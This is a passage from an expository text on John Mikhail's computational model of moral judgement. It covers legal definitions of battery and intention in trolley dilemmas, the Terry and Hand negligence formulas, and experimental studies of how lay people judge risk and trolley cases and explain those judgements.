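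Intent is the most troublesome element, because the law uses the word for two different states of mind. A person legally intends a result if they want it, but also if they are substantially certain that it will follow. Mikhail borrows an example from the legal philosopher John Finnis to show how odd this is. A golfer who is sure that he cannot hit the ball across a pond, but tries as hard as he can, legally intends to lose the ball in the water. Mikhail therefore splits the definition in two and puts it in terms that a psychologist or programmer could use:

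- Purposeful battery = [voluntary movement, goal of harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact]
- Knowing battery = [voluntary movement, belief that harmful or offensive contact will follow, harmful contact]

In the vocabulary of tort law, Footbridge contains a purposeful battery and Bystander contains a knowing one. This is the same as the distinction between I-generation and K-generation.

In earlier work Mikhail used a shorter formula from the legal scholar William Prosser, who described battery as contact that is neither permitted nor privileged. Mikhail later decided this was incomplete because it does not mention harm or require a voluntary act. Under the newer formula, only the collision in the Footbridge tree is clearly a harmful battery, since touching and throwing the man may be offensive but need not injure him. The verdict stays the same because the collision is itself a means.

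The first edition of the *Restatement* had two further elements, lack of consent and lack of privilege. The second edition moved them to separate sections on defences. This did not change the law, but it suits a program, which can check for the three basic elements first and consider defences only if all three are present.

A defence can change the program's verdict from forbidden to permissible. Suppose that a man on the track has not noticed the trolley, and a bystander shoves him clear and breaks his arm. The shove is purposeful contact that causes harm. It is also the means of saving him, so double effect cannot justify it. Without another defence, the program would classify the rescue as forbidden. Consent makes the shove permissible, since the man would obviously agree if there were time to ask him.

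The rules give a different result for Footbridge if the man on the bridge understands the situation and asks the bystander to push him. Because he consents, there are no longer any batteries. The homicide remains, but it was already a side effect in the original case, and it now meets the conditions of double effect, so the rules permit the push. Criminal law would not permit it, because in general nobody can consent to being killed. The programmer therefore has to decide how far consent extends.

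Privilege covers cases such as self-defence. Someone who knocks down an attacker intends the contact and uses it as a means, so double effect does not justify the act either. The program therefore needs a separate rule.

Defences require more of a program than the basic elements do. Boxers consent to being punched, and hockey players consent to rough contact but not to a fistfight. A doctor and a molester can make the same movements, so whether there was a battery depends on what the patient agreed to and what the doctor was thinking. Mikhail suggests that some other animals may represent the simple pattern of deliberate harmful contact, but that at least some of the thinking behind the defences is uniquely human.

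### Who decides what the bystander intended

In both stories, the person who draws the tree supplies the intention by assuming that the aim was good. The causal chain then determines which events are means to that aim.

On these two cases, a program could therefore give the same answers as Mikhail's without representing intention. It could instead check whether the five would still survive if the man were not there. In Footbridge they would die, because nothing else would stop the trolley. In Bystander they would live, because the trolley could still be turned onto the empty side track.

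A means has to come before its end, but a side effect can too, so such a program cannot identify a means just by checking whether the battery comes before the rescue. Suppose the side track loops back to the main track, so that turning the trolley saves the five only if something stops it on the loop. If the only thing there is a heavy man, his body has to stop the trolley, so the collision is a means and the rules forbid pulling the lever. If there is also a boulder on the loop behind the man, the trolley still hits him first, but the boulder would have stopped it anyway. The battery still comes before the rescue, but it is now a side effect, and the verdict changes to "permissible".

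A bad motive can change the model's verdict even when the events stay the same. If the person in Bystander pulls the lever because he hates the man on the side track, and doesn't care about the five, the death is his end and belongs on the trunk, so the model returns "forbidden". The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 2008 that this confuses the permissibility of an act with the quality of a person's reasons. Pulling the lever may be permissible for anyone, even if this man deserves criticism for why he did it. Scanlon's argument is about what is right, but it also raises a problem for the model. When people say "that was wrong", they may be judging the man and not the act, and a program that returns a single verdict cannot distinguish the two.

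It is also unclear how much the worked examples prove, because Mikhail knew how most people judge Footbridge and Bystander before he drew the trees. Someone who knows the right answer can usually find a tree that produces it. A fairer test would have one group of people supply the structure of the trees and another supply the verdicts. In *Presumed Innocent?* and *The Mental Representation of Moral Acts* (2018), Mikhail and the psychologists Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie later studied the assumed intentions and the structure of the trees.

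### How finely to divide an intention

The verdict on Footbridge depends on the bystander intending a battery. A bystander could deny this: "I never meant to hurt him. I only wanted something heavy to stop the trolley, and I would have been glad if he had been made of steel and escaped unhurt." On this account, the bystander intends the man to stop the trolley, and his injuries are an unwelcome side effect. If the program classifies them that way, the principle of double effect will permit the push.

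Philippa Foot raised the difficulty in 1967, in the article that introduced the trolley driver. She imagined cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They have a stick of dynamite. It would be absurd for them to say that they intend only to blow the man to pieces and merely foresee his death. The natural reply is that blowing him to pieces is too close to killing him for the two to be separated, which is why philosophers call this the closeness problem. But it is hard to say how close is too close. Jonathan Bennett later pointed out that even a bomber who attacks civilians to break a country's morale needs them only to seem dead until the war ends.

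Mikhail's model avoids part of this problem because it already treats the man's death in Footbridge as a side effect and requires only the battery to be intended. Even an intended battery does not require the agent to want any harm. Under the *Restatement*, someone who intends an offensive contact and causes a harmful one has committed a harmful battery. A contact is offensive if it would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity, as being thrown in front of a trolley surely would. So the bystander who wishes the man were made of steel has still committed a purposeful battery.

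This distinguishes the two cases by whether the bystander intends contact. In Footbridge they want the trolley to hit the man, whether or not it hurts him, while in Bystander they don't want it to touch anyone. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a similar solution in 1989, based on whether the agent's plan requires the victim to be involved rather than whether it requires the victim to be harmed.

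But the closeness problem can return in a smaller form, because the bystander may intend only a contact and merely know that it is offensive. American courts have disagreed about a similar question. In *Wagner v. State* (2005), the Utah Supreme Court held that it is enough to intend a contact that turns out to be harmful or offensive. In *White v. Muniz* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the person must also intend the harm or offence. A programmer who follows the Utah rule can forbid the push without further inquiry. Under the Colorado rule, the programmer has to ask whether the bystander wanted the offence or only foresaw it, and double effect might permit the push if the offence was only foreseen.

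The Utah rule also has a drawback. If intending the contact is enough, surgeons commit purposeful battery whenever they operate, and so does anyone who injures a stranger by shoving them out of danger. The program can clear these people only through consent, so a simpler definition of intention makes it rely more on the defences.

The time labels suggest another way to divide intentions. Mikhail's trees give the battery in Footbridge the same time as the collision, t(+n), and the same place on the trunk, while the death has a later time and its own branch. A program could easily apply a rule that puts a legal label in the same place as the event it describes and gives later consequences a place of their own. It is less clear why the difference between an injury at the moment of impact and one a second later should matter morally, or to the people whose judgements the program is meant to match.

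### What the model leaves to the reader

Mikhail's chapter also quotes the logician Gottlob Frege's demand that "every jump must be barred from our deductions". The model best meets this standard in its middle step, where a short program could check the prohibitions and most of double effect once someone has supplied a tree with its causes, good and bad effects, and legal labels. The jumps are mainly before and after this step.

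Before judging a case, the reader has to turn its sentences into events. This takes knowledge of the physical world, to work out that a large body can stop a trolley, and of people, to work out that the man has not agreed to be pushed. The conversion rules specify what information to recover, but following them is not enough without this knowledge. Programmers who later wrote the doctrine of double effect into software mostly entered the causes and effects by hand.

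The model must then determine whether the good effects outweigh the bad. Counting is enough when the choice is between five lives and one, but the model has no general scale for comparing a death with a lost limb, or an old person with a child. Double effect, as it stands, also forbids pushing the man even to save a million people. A programmer who wanted a different answer would need another justification, perhaps one closer to the broader legal defence of necessity. The condition about better alternatives is harder still to implement, because the program would have to generate options the story does not mention, such as shouting a warning.

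Mikhail deliberately leaves some terms open. He does not define "voluntary", arguing that none of the article's cases depend on it, and he sets aside how certain "substantially certain" has to be. The second omission matters little in trolley cases, where the story fixes the outcomes. Most real accidents are uncertain, and for those Mikhail relies on a separate calculus of risk. "Offensive" refers to a reasonable sense of dignity, which varies with the customs of the time and place, so the programmer needs to know those customs.

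The linguist Ray Jackendoff argues in *The Natural Logic of Morals* (2009) that a moral grammar belongs inside a wider theory of social cognition, meaning how people understand one another and their relationships. The list of gaps supports this view, because consent, reasonable offence and the presumption of good intentions all depend on understanding people, and none is used only for moral judgement.

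## Unreasonable risk: the legal formulas and experiments with lay judges

A driver who speeds through a village will probably hurt nobody, but people still judge whether the driver took too great a risk. Lawyers treat such cases as a question of negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Mikhail's model evaluates them with a calculus of risk based on *Negligence*, a 1915 article by the legal scholar Henry Terry.

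### Terry's five variables

For Terry, conduct is negligent when it involves an unreasonably great risk of causing damage. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on five things:

1. The magnitude of the risk, which is the probability that the conduct will cause harm.
2. The value of the principal object, which is whatever the conduct puts in danger.
3. The value of the collateral object, which is whatever the person is trying to achieve.
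4. The utility of the risk, which is the probability that taking it will achieve the collateral object.
5. The necessity of the risk, which is the probability that the person would not achieve the collateral object without it.

Terry treated these as factors to weigh. Mikhail turns them into an inequality, on which a risk is unreasonable when:

magnitude × value of principal object > value of collateral object × utility × necessity

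The left side is the harm to expect from taking the risk, and the right side is the benefit to expect from it.

Terry's example was *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1871). Eckert ran to help a child on the track in front of a train. The child survived, but the train killed Eckert. The railroad argued that it owed nothing for the death because Eckert had been negligent about his own safety, but the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict against the railroad. The principal object here is Eckert's life, and the collateral object is the child's.

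Terry gave no figures, so the ones below are only illustrations. In them, each life counts as 1 and Eckert has an assumed 30% chance of dying.

| Version of the case | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckert will probably succeed, and the child probably can't escape alone | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | Reasonable |
| The train is too close for a rescue to have much chance | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Unreasonable |
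| The child is already climbing off the track | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Unreasonable |
| There is a dog on the track, valued at 0.05 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027 | Unreasonable |

Multiplying utility by necessity gives the right benefit only if utility means the chance that Eckert succeeds if the child would otherwise have died. Suppose the child has a 50% chance of surviving without help and a 70% chance if Eckert goes. A programmer who enters 0.7 for utility and 0.5 for necessity gets a benefit of 0.35, which exceeds Eckert's own 0.3 chance of dying and makes the attempt seem reasonable. But Eckert raises the child's chances by only 0.2, which is less than his own risk. The correct utility is 0.4, which multiplied by 0.5 gives 0.2.

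The calculus can't replace the rules on intentional harm. In Footbridge, pushing the man is certain to kill him and save five others, so the inequality would make the push reasonable. A program that used both the calculus and the rules would have to check for an unjustified battery first.

### The Hand formula

A shorter version of the calculus is much better known. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, the federal judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B < PL.

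*On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) shows how the two versions correspond. P and L are Terry's first two variables. The other three are all aspects of B, because the burden of being careful is whatever the person gives up by not taking the risk.

Eckert's precaution would have been to stay off the track, and PL is again 0.3. Gilles points out that B should be only how much Eckert's attempt improved the child's chances, multiplied by the value of the child's life. If B were set at 1, the full value of the child's life, it would exceed PL even if the rescue were hopeless or the child were already safe. With Gilles's value for B, Hand's formula gives the same answers as Terry's, but the programmer has to work out the utility and necessity of the rescue before entering B.

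Neither version provides a way to compare different kinds of loss. In an example from Gilles, a surgeon could have ordered $1,000 of tests that would have avoided a 1% chance of the patient losing the use of a leg. Someone still has to decide how bad that loss is. Gilles lists several theories for deciding this. Some economists would use the amount that people are willing to pay, others would use the effect on welfare, and some philosophers would balance one person's freedom of action against another's security. A program could produce different verdicts on the same facts depending on which theory its author chose.

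Hand did not think anyone could calculate with the formula. Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, quotes a 1949 opinion in which Hand called attempts to put numbers on the variables "illusory" and said they were useful at most for drawing attention to the factor that matters in a particular case. In 1940 Hand had described the decision as a "choice between incommensurables", which the law leaves to a jury because a jury's answer is the most likely to fit commonly accepted standards. Keating defends the formula as a list of what to consider, and blames Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a judge, for turning it into an economic calculation.

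### Whether courts reason this way

Mikhail expects the rules of the moral sense to resemble those of the common law, so it matters whether courts use such a test. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that they seldom do. According to Wright, legal academics invented the test and put it into the first *Restatement of Torts* in 1934, with almost no support from earlier cases. Hand was a federal judge for five decades but mentioned it in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and did not use it to settle negligence in any of them. Wright thinks that courts apply standards of care that vary with the rights of the people involved and the relationships between them.

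Keating views Terry more favourably, as having distilled the five factors from a careful study of the cases. Gilles accepts that judicial opinions in most American states recognise the balancing approach as authoritative. This is partly compatible with Wright's claim, since a court can endorse a test and then decide the case on other grounds. But if Wright is correct about the early cases, the resemblance between Mikhail's calculus and the law is weaker evidence about the moral sense, because the calculus would then match what a few professors thought rather than what generations of judges had decided about real accidents.

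Jury verdicts should be better evidence of ordinary moral judgement, but they are hard to interpret. American judges typically tell juries to apply the standard of a reasonable person without defining it, and juries give no reasons for their verdicts.

Some famous verdicts look like rejections of Hand's formula. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto without an $11 safety feature that would have helped prevent deadly explosions. Ford argued that adding the feature to all its vehicles would have cost $137 million and prevented only $49.5 million in harm. B was therefore greater than PL, but the jury found Ford negligent.

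Emad Atiq's *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (2026) suggests that such juries object only to adding up everyone's burdens and losses. Atiq's version first compares the person who would bear the largest burden from the precaution with the person who faces the largest expected loss without it. It then compares further pairs, and the totals count only if individuals' burdens and losses are roughly on a par. The plaintiff in a case about Scripto cigarette lighters argued similarly. She said that childproofing would cost $50 million and prevent at least $200 million in harm, but she added that each buyer would pay only a few cents more, while a person with children stood to lose far more. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find the company negligent.

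Under Atiq's version, Ford's decision is not automatically unreasonable. Ford's totals imply about 12.5 million vehicles, so the average expected loss was about $4 per vehicle, still less than $11. Dividing both totals by the same number of people cannot change which is larger. To make a program reach the jury's verdict, a programmer would have to assume that some people faced much more than the average risk, that Ford put too low a price on a death, or that we should not discount a death because it was unlikely.

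Atiq's version of the formula is identical to the standard one when only two people are involved. Atiq thinks the formula is attractive in such cases because it is impartial. A builder who won't pay for scaffolding that costs less than the expected damage to a neighbour's shed treats the neighbour's interests as less important than his own. So if people use the formula at all, they should use it in a dispute between two neighbours.

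### What lay judges attend to

Experiments on these judgements began in the 1960s. In 1967 Edward Green asked 192 people about a child who had fallen into a homeowner's swimming pool. They were less likely to hold the homeowner liable when the fence around the pool was six feet high instead of three. With the lower fence, the proportion of young children in the neighbourhood also affected their verdicts. In 1988 Marylie Karlovac and John Darley described to 236 students a man who had parked a heavy construction buggy on a slope. The students rated him less negligent when he had taken more precautions. They also generally rated him less negligent when a runaway buggy would do less damage, at least if he had taken few precautions. Neither study stated the cost of a precaution in the same units as the expected loss, so the participants may have compared costs with benefits or simply disliked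 large risks.

In two experiments with 210 participants, published in 2021, the legal scholar and psychologist Christopher Brett Jaeger told participants whether a precaution was worth its cost under the Hand formula and what percentage of people would have taken it. Their judgements followed what other people would have done and were unaffected by the costs and benefits.

People who treat custom as the standard of care are closer to nineteenth-century judges than to Hand. In 1890 a Pennsylvania court held that the ordinary usage of a business was the "unbending test of negligence". Hand rejected that view in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) because an entire trade may have been too slow to adopt a new safety device. Keating thinks the main achievement of the Hand formula was to give courts a way to criticise custom.

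Cost and benefit do affect judgements when people have no information about custom. In 2022 Shoham Choshen-Hillel, Ehud Guttel and Alon Harel asked participants about a farmer whose spray could damage trees on neighbouring farms. The spray was worth $5,000 to the farmer, and the expected damage was either $100 or $7,000. Participants were more likely to call the spraying unreasonable when the damage exceeded the benefit. They were also more likely to call it unreasonable when the farmer sprayed to grow an extra $5,000 of fruit than when the aim was to save $5,000 of fruit from pests. The Hand formula treats these two benefits as equal, so a program based on it would not reproduce this difference.

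### Separating the three inputs

None of these studies could show how much weight people give to P and L apart from comparing them with B. Jaeger investigated this in five preregistered experiments with 1,046 American adults (*The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, 2025). Each participant read one short case and rated, from 1 to 8, how strongly they agreed that the defendant had been negligent.

Jaeger was testing two theories. On the economic theory, conduct is unreasonable when the burden of avoiding a risk is less than the probability of harm times its size (B < PL). On the theory that legal scholars call Kantian, it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on other people without their consent. The strictest Kantians think this is true however great the burden of avoiding the risk.

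In the first experiment, a farmer called Dylan chose a cheap farming method that might cause a landslide, and a landslide destroyed the barn of a neighbour, Pat. A safer method would have cost $6 more in some versions and $100,000 more in others (B). The chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20% (P), and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000 (L). The expected loss therefore ranged from $8 to $80,000. Since $6 is below that range and $100,000 is above it, someone who used only the Hand formula would change their verdict only when B changed, whatever the values of P and L.

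The second experiment, loosely based on the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), concerned a man who built a cricket field without safety netting, and a ball injured someone in the park next door. The third used the same story with a company as the defendant. The fourth returned to the farmers, with new figures that varied B and P by the same factor of 100. The fifth repeated the fourth but stated which method cost-benefit analysis favoured.

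The table shows how many points each change added to the average rating. The figures in brackets are Jaeger's effect sizes, which measure the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the variation due to the other factors is removed. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Experiment | Precaution cheap instead of costly (B) | Harm likely instead of unlikely (P) | Loss large instead of small (L) |
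|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 1.6 (0.145) | 1.0 (0.058) | No significant effect |
| 2. Cricket, individual | 0.8 (0.064) | 0.5 (0.022) | 0.8 (0.053) |
| 3. Cricket, company | No significant effect | 0.7 (0.048) | No significant effect |
| 4. Farmer, new figures | 0.8 (0.034) | 1.4 (0.099) | Not tested separately |
| 5. Farmer, analysis stated | 1.3 (0.102) | 0.9 (0.056) | Not tested separately |

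B mattered in four of the five experiments, so the formula captures something about how people judge. But P mattered in all five, even though it never changed which side of the inequality was larger. In one version of the first experiment, Dylan would have had to spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $800. Under the Hand formula he was not negligent, but 44% of participants judged him negligent for not spending the money. Atiq's version of the formula doesn't help here, because the case involves only two people.

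The participants in the first experiment do not seem to have multiplied P by L. Both varied by a factor of 100 and so changed PL equally, but P moved the average rating by about one point and L by 0.02. If people had applied the formula by degrees, rating a defendant as more negligent the further PL exceeded B, P would have affected the ratings without any separate concern about risk, but L should have affected them just as much.

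It is less clear that people generally care more about P than about L. Jaeger varied L independently in only three experiments. In the second, which involved an injury, L had a larger effect than P. In the third, L had no significant effect on the ratings, but it did when Jaeger converted the ratings into verdicts of negligent or not negligent. People may pay more attention to how badly someone might be hurt than to how much a barn is worth.

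The fifth experiment helps distinguish competence from performance. Jaeger gave participants the answer to the Hand formula's arithmetic, and P still affected their ratings. A defender of the formula therefore can't say that participants were trying to apply it but used P as a shortcut because they couldn't do the calculation. The extra weight on P may still be an error in performance, but it would need another cause.

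Jaeger also mentions an explanation that isn't specific to morality. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that most people prefer a 45% chance of losing $6,000 to a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. If people give more weight to the probability of a loss than to its size even with their own money, a programmer might be able to use the same weighting for negligence. This would fit Mikhail's claim that moral judgement is computational, but would not support the claim that its rules are specific to morality.

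### What people said had influenced them

After giving a verdict, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much each piece of information had influenced them. In the first experiment, their average ratings for B, P and L were 6.4, 6.7 and 6.9, which did not differ significantly, although L had no detectable effect on their verdicts. In the third, they again rated all three about equally, but only P had a significant effect.

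In the fourth experiment, participants said that L had influenced them most and B least. Yet B had influenced their verdicts in the expected direction, while they judged Dylan more harshly when L was low, which nobody would defend as a principle. This happened because Jaeger had made the barn worth less in the versions with a high chance of a landslide, to keep the comparison between B and PL fixed. In the fifth experiment, participants rated B's influence lowest of all, at 5.2, although changing B had shifted their verdicts by 1.3 points.

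These answers support the idea that people can't observe how they reach such judgements, and they are a reason not to build a program from what people say about their own reasoning. But they aren't conclusive, because each participant saw only one value of each variable and had no way to tell how a different value would have changed their verdict. Someone who says the value of the barn played a role may only mean that they thought about it.

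### The defendant's state of mind and the outcome

In law, negligence depends on what the defendant did, so it should make no difference whether they knew about the danger. But Francesco Margoni and Teneille Brown found in 2023 that mock jurors were more likely to blame defendants and hold them liable if the defendants knew that their actions were risky, at least when they believed the risk was high. All the defendants in Jaeger's 2025 experiments knew the figures, which may be one reason participants judged them so severely. In the second experiment, 69% found the man negligent even when netting was expensive and an injury was unlikely and minor, though in that case he would not be negligent under either the economic or the Kantian theory.

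The outcome should not matter in law either, because the question is whether the precautions were adequate given what was known beforehand. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether people ignore the outcome, using a story about a city and a possible flood. Three quarters of the people who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify further precautions. Among others who were told that the flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking them. Markus Kneer reported in 2022 that lay judgements of whether a precaution is reasonable also depend on the outcome.

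The outcome could affect a program's verdict in two ways. It may increase P, since people who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. It may also affect the verdict directly, if people feel that whoever caused the damage should pay for it. Jaeger's participants read that the court would make the defendant pay only if the defendant was negligent, so anyone who wanted the victim compensated had to call the defendant negligent. Because harm occurred in every version of those cases, the experiments can't show how much it added to the ratings.

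### Writing the function

A programmer trying to match these judgements could start with the Hand formula but would have to change it considerably. The program would need to give P extra weight and take account of custom, whether the defendant was seeking a gain or avoiding a loss, whether the defendant was aware of the danger, and whether the defendant caused harm. It might also need to treat companies differently, since B had no significant effect when the defendant was a company. Jaeger suggests that people may be less willing to excuse a company for avoiding an expensive precaution, but a single experiment can't establish this.

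It is also unclear how the program should combine these inputs. In Jaeger's fifth experiment, the average rating was 4.1 when the precaution was expensive and the harm unlikely, and at least 5.8 in the other three combinations. This suggests a simple rule that the defendant was negligent unless the precaution was expensive and the harm unlikely. In 1966 the British judge Lord Reid suggested a similar rule, under which the burden of a precaution matters only if the risk is small. But the fourth experiment used the same figures without stating the cost-benefit answer, and the effects of B and P added together. So even the form of the function seems to depend on how the case is presented.

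B, P and L together explained at most 20.5% of the variation in participants' ratings. Most of the rest must come from differences between participants, including random ones, because Jaeger's statistical model already allowed for every combination of B, P and L, and everyone in the same condition read essentially the same story. Jaeger instead concludes that other considerations must affect people's judgements. Participants' written explanations also varied, with some giving economic reasons and others Kantian ones. A program that returned the average rating might not reproduce any individual's reasoning. It could do better by representing several kinds of judge, but it would then need to be told which kind to imitate.

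The experiments are also a limited test of Mikhail's model, because they did not vary utility or necessity, the last two of Terry's variables. Both were 1 in Jaeger's cases, since the risky choice was certain to save money and the defendant could not have saved it by being careful. This reduces Terry's inequality to Hand's. An experiment on rescues like Eckert's could vary the rescuer's chance of success and the child's chance of escaping alone, to test whether people consider both utility and necessity and whether they multiply them.

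## Experiments on trolley cases and what people can say about their judgements

Jaeger's participants were poor at identifying what had influenced their verdicts on negligence. Psychologists had already found something similar with trolley cases. In a typical experiment, people judge two stories that differ in one respect, and anyone who judges them differently has to explain why. If people's verdicts follow a distinction that they can't state, the rule behind it could be part of the unconscious computation that Mikhail describes.

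*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reported three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. One result, in the slides for *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, compares answers to Bystander and Footbridge from 40 participants. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the answers depart from what we would expect if the story made no difference, was 29.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 11 less than once in a thousand experiments.

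The verdicts fitted Mikhail's act trees and were much the same for men and women. Participants' explanations varied widely and consistently failed to state the principles that the researchers thought lay behind the verdicts. One participant wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." However, the published report is a one-page abstract that omits how many explanations failed and how the researchers scored them.

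Bystander and Footbridge also differ in several ways, which means that many rules could explain why people judge them differently. Mikhail later extended the set to twelve trolley cases. Most of them change something the model treats as important, such as whether the main track holds five people or an expensive machine.

### Four cases on a website

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, including Mikhail, tested four such cases in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), using a website called the Moral Sense Test. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part between September 2003 and January 2004, though most were American. Each person read three dilemmas and a control story with an obvious answer. The main analysis used only the first story each person judged, so that earlier stories could not influence the results.

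| Case | How the five survive | Participants who called it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise, a passenger, turns the train onto a side track where one person is standing | The train leaves the main track | 89% |
| Frank shoves a heavy man off a footbridge | The man's body stops the train | 11% |
| Ned turns the train onto a loop where a heavy man is standing | The man's body slows the train | 56% |
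| Oscar turns the train onto a loop where a man is standing in front of a heavy object | The object slows the train | 72% |

Hauser and colleagues accept that at least three things could explain why people judge Denise and Frank differently. Frank uses the man as a means, touches him, and exposes him to a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch and redirect a train, so neither touching nor a new danger can explain why people judge them differently. According to the principle of double effect, the important difference is that Ned needs the train to hit the man and Oscar does not.

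### How much the loop cases prove

People were more lenient towards Oscar by 16 percentage points, a difference much too large to be due to chance in a sample of 2,612. Mikhail's own participants gave similar answers. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that 52% of them called the act impermissible when the man's body was the means of slowing the train, and 38% when his death was a side effect.

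These results support the principle of double effect but pose a problem for a program based on it. Mikhail's rules forbid what Ned does, but a small majority of the web participants judged it permissible. Even in Mikhail's sample, the rules matched the judgements of only 52% of people, so the program would do little better than chance. Thomson, who invented the loop case in 1985, thought that an extra piece of track could not make a major moral difference. Most people may partly agree with her, since the difference in approval between Ned and Oscar is only about a fifth of that between Denise and Frank.

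The two loop stories also differ in ways unrelated to double effect. In Ned's story, the phrase "the heavy object is a man" could offend readers by describing a person as a thing. In Oscar's story, the driver faints and the train is moving faster. Small differences in wording matter more when the effect they might explain is small.

When the same people judged both loop cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suggest that people who see two such similar stories together feel pressure to answer consistently. On this view, the first answers are better evidence of competence. But people who compare the cases and decide they are morally alike may be giving a more considered judgement. A programmer has to choose which answers to reproduce, and the choice largely determines whether the program needs a rule about means.

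*Omissions and Byproducts* gives another reason the distinction is hard to maintain. Oscar can foresee that the train will hit the man on its way to the object, so someone could see the man's death as part of the plan and judge Oscar and Ned alike.

Mikhail took part in the research behind both loop samples, so they are not independent confirmation. In 2012 the philosopher S. Matthew Liao and colleagues found that verdicts on the loop also depend on which other trolley case people have just read. The evidence from other dilemmas is better. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) calls the effects of harming someone as a means and of using bodily force well supported. But the two effects may not be separate, since Greene, Cushman and colleagues reported in 2009 that bodily force made an act seem worse only when the harm was a means.

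### Explaining the difference between two verdicts

Hauser and colleagues also collected explanations from 597 people who permitted Denise's act and forbade Frank's. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it gave any factual difference between the stories as the reason. For example, "He pushed someone and she only turned a train" would have been sufficient.

The researchers discarded 267 answers that were blank or added facts to the story, such as a claim that a man's body can't stop a train. Only 30% of the remaining 330 gave a sufficient explanation. Many people wrote that their judgement was a gut feeling. Others justified one verdict by counting lives and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without explaining why they had changed principles. Even among people who had read moral philosophy, only 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of everyone else.

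The researchers wrote to people who had seen only one of the loop cases and asked them to judge the other, about 20 weeks later on average. Of the 207 who replied, 68 permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. The researchers discarded unclear or unusable explanations, and only three of the remaining 23 were sufficient.

The follow-up sample was small, and the researchers contacted only people who had judged Ned's act forbidden or Oscar's permissible. If someone's standards had changed, or they answered carelessly, their judgements of the two cases could differ only in the direction that double effect predicts. Some of the 68 may therefore have had no principle to state.

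### Three principles, and which ones people could state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared three principles in one experiment:

- The action principle: harm caused by acting is worse than the same harm caused by failing to act.
- The intention principle: harm used as a means is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
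- The contact principle: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than the same harm without touching.

On the same website, 332 people rated acts from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Each principle had six pairs of stories, and the stories in a pair differed only in the feature the principle concerns. For example, in one story a man pushes someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway boxcar, and in the other a man pulls a lever that drops the victim. Average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

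Participants then saw up to five pairs that they had judged in line with a principle and explained their ratings. The table shows how the researchers classified 526 explanations. An explanation could belong to more than one category.

| What people wrote | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason that accounted for both ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A reason that did not account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
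| That they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| That there was no moral difference after all | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Facts not in the story, or a claim to have answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People could usually state the action principle, but rarely the intention principle. They could often identify contact as the difference between cases, but some were then unwilling to defend that distinction. One participant admitted judging pulling the lever more leniently than pushing only because it felt less active, and could no longer defend the difference.

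The boxcar stories also test Mikhail's rules on the trapdoor case, where the rules forbid both the drop and the push. Participants rated pulling a lever to drop the man 1.07 points more permissible than pushing him. They rated a lever that diverted the boxcar and dropped the man only as a side effect another 0.50 points more permissible. So people seem to care whether harm is a means, as Mikhail predicts, but in these stories they care more about contact. The trapdoor verdict could still be right, since people could think that both acts are forbidden and one is worse. But to reproduce how strongly people object, a program would need something that Mikhail's rules leave out.

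Cushman and colleagues conclude that moral judgement involves several systems, some open to conscious reasoning and others not. They contrast this with Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism. But their data could also fit a single unconscious mechanism that uses all three principles, if people find some of the principles easier to notice afterwards. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that people who stated the action principle may have worked it out only when asked.

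Some people may also have failed to explain a difference between their ratings because it arose by chance. This may have happened more often with the intention principle, which changed the average rating by half a point or less in five of its six pairs. Cushman and colleagues partly checked for this by accounting for the size of the average difference in each pair, and people were still worse at explaining judgements that followed the intention principle.

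### What an unexplained judgement reveals

These experiments are good evidence that people respond to how a harm comes about as well as to how many people die, and that they don't always reach a moral verdict by applying a principle they could state. It is much harder to show which unconscious process they use instead.

The loop cases do not even rule out a program that ignores intentions and only checks whether the five would survive if the man were not there. Without him, Ned's plan fails and Oscar's still works.

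Learned reactions could also explain part of the results. *Models of morality* suggests that people attach values to actions through experience, and that these values compete with a calculation of the likely outcome. Pushing someone often hurts them, while flipping a switch rarely hurts anyone, which could explain why people object more to the push than to the trapdoor. A person whose verdict came from such a reaction would have trouble stating a principle because they hadn't used one.

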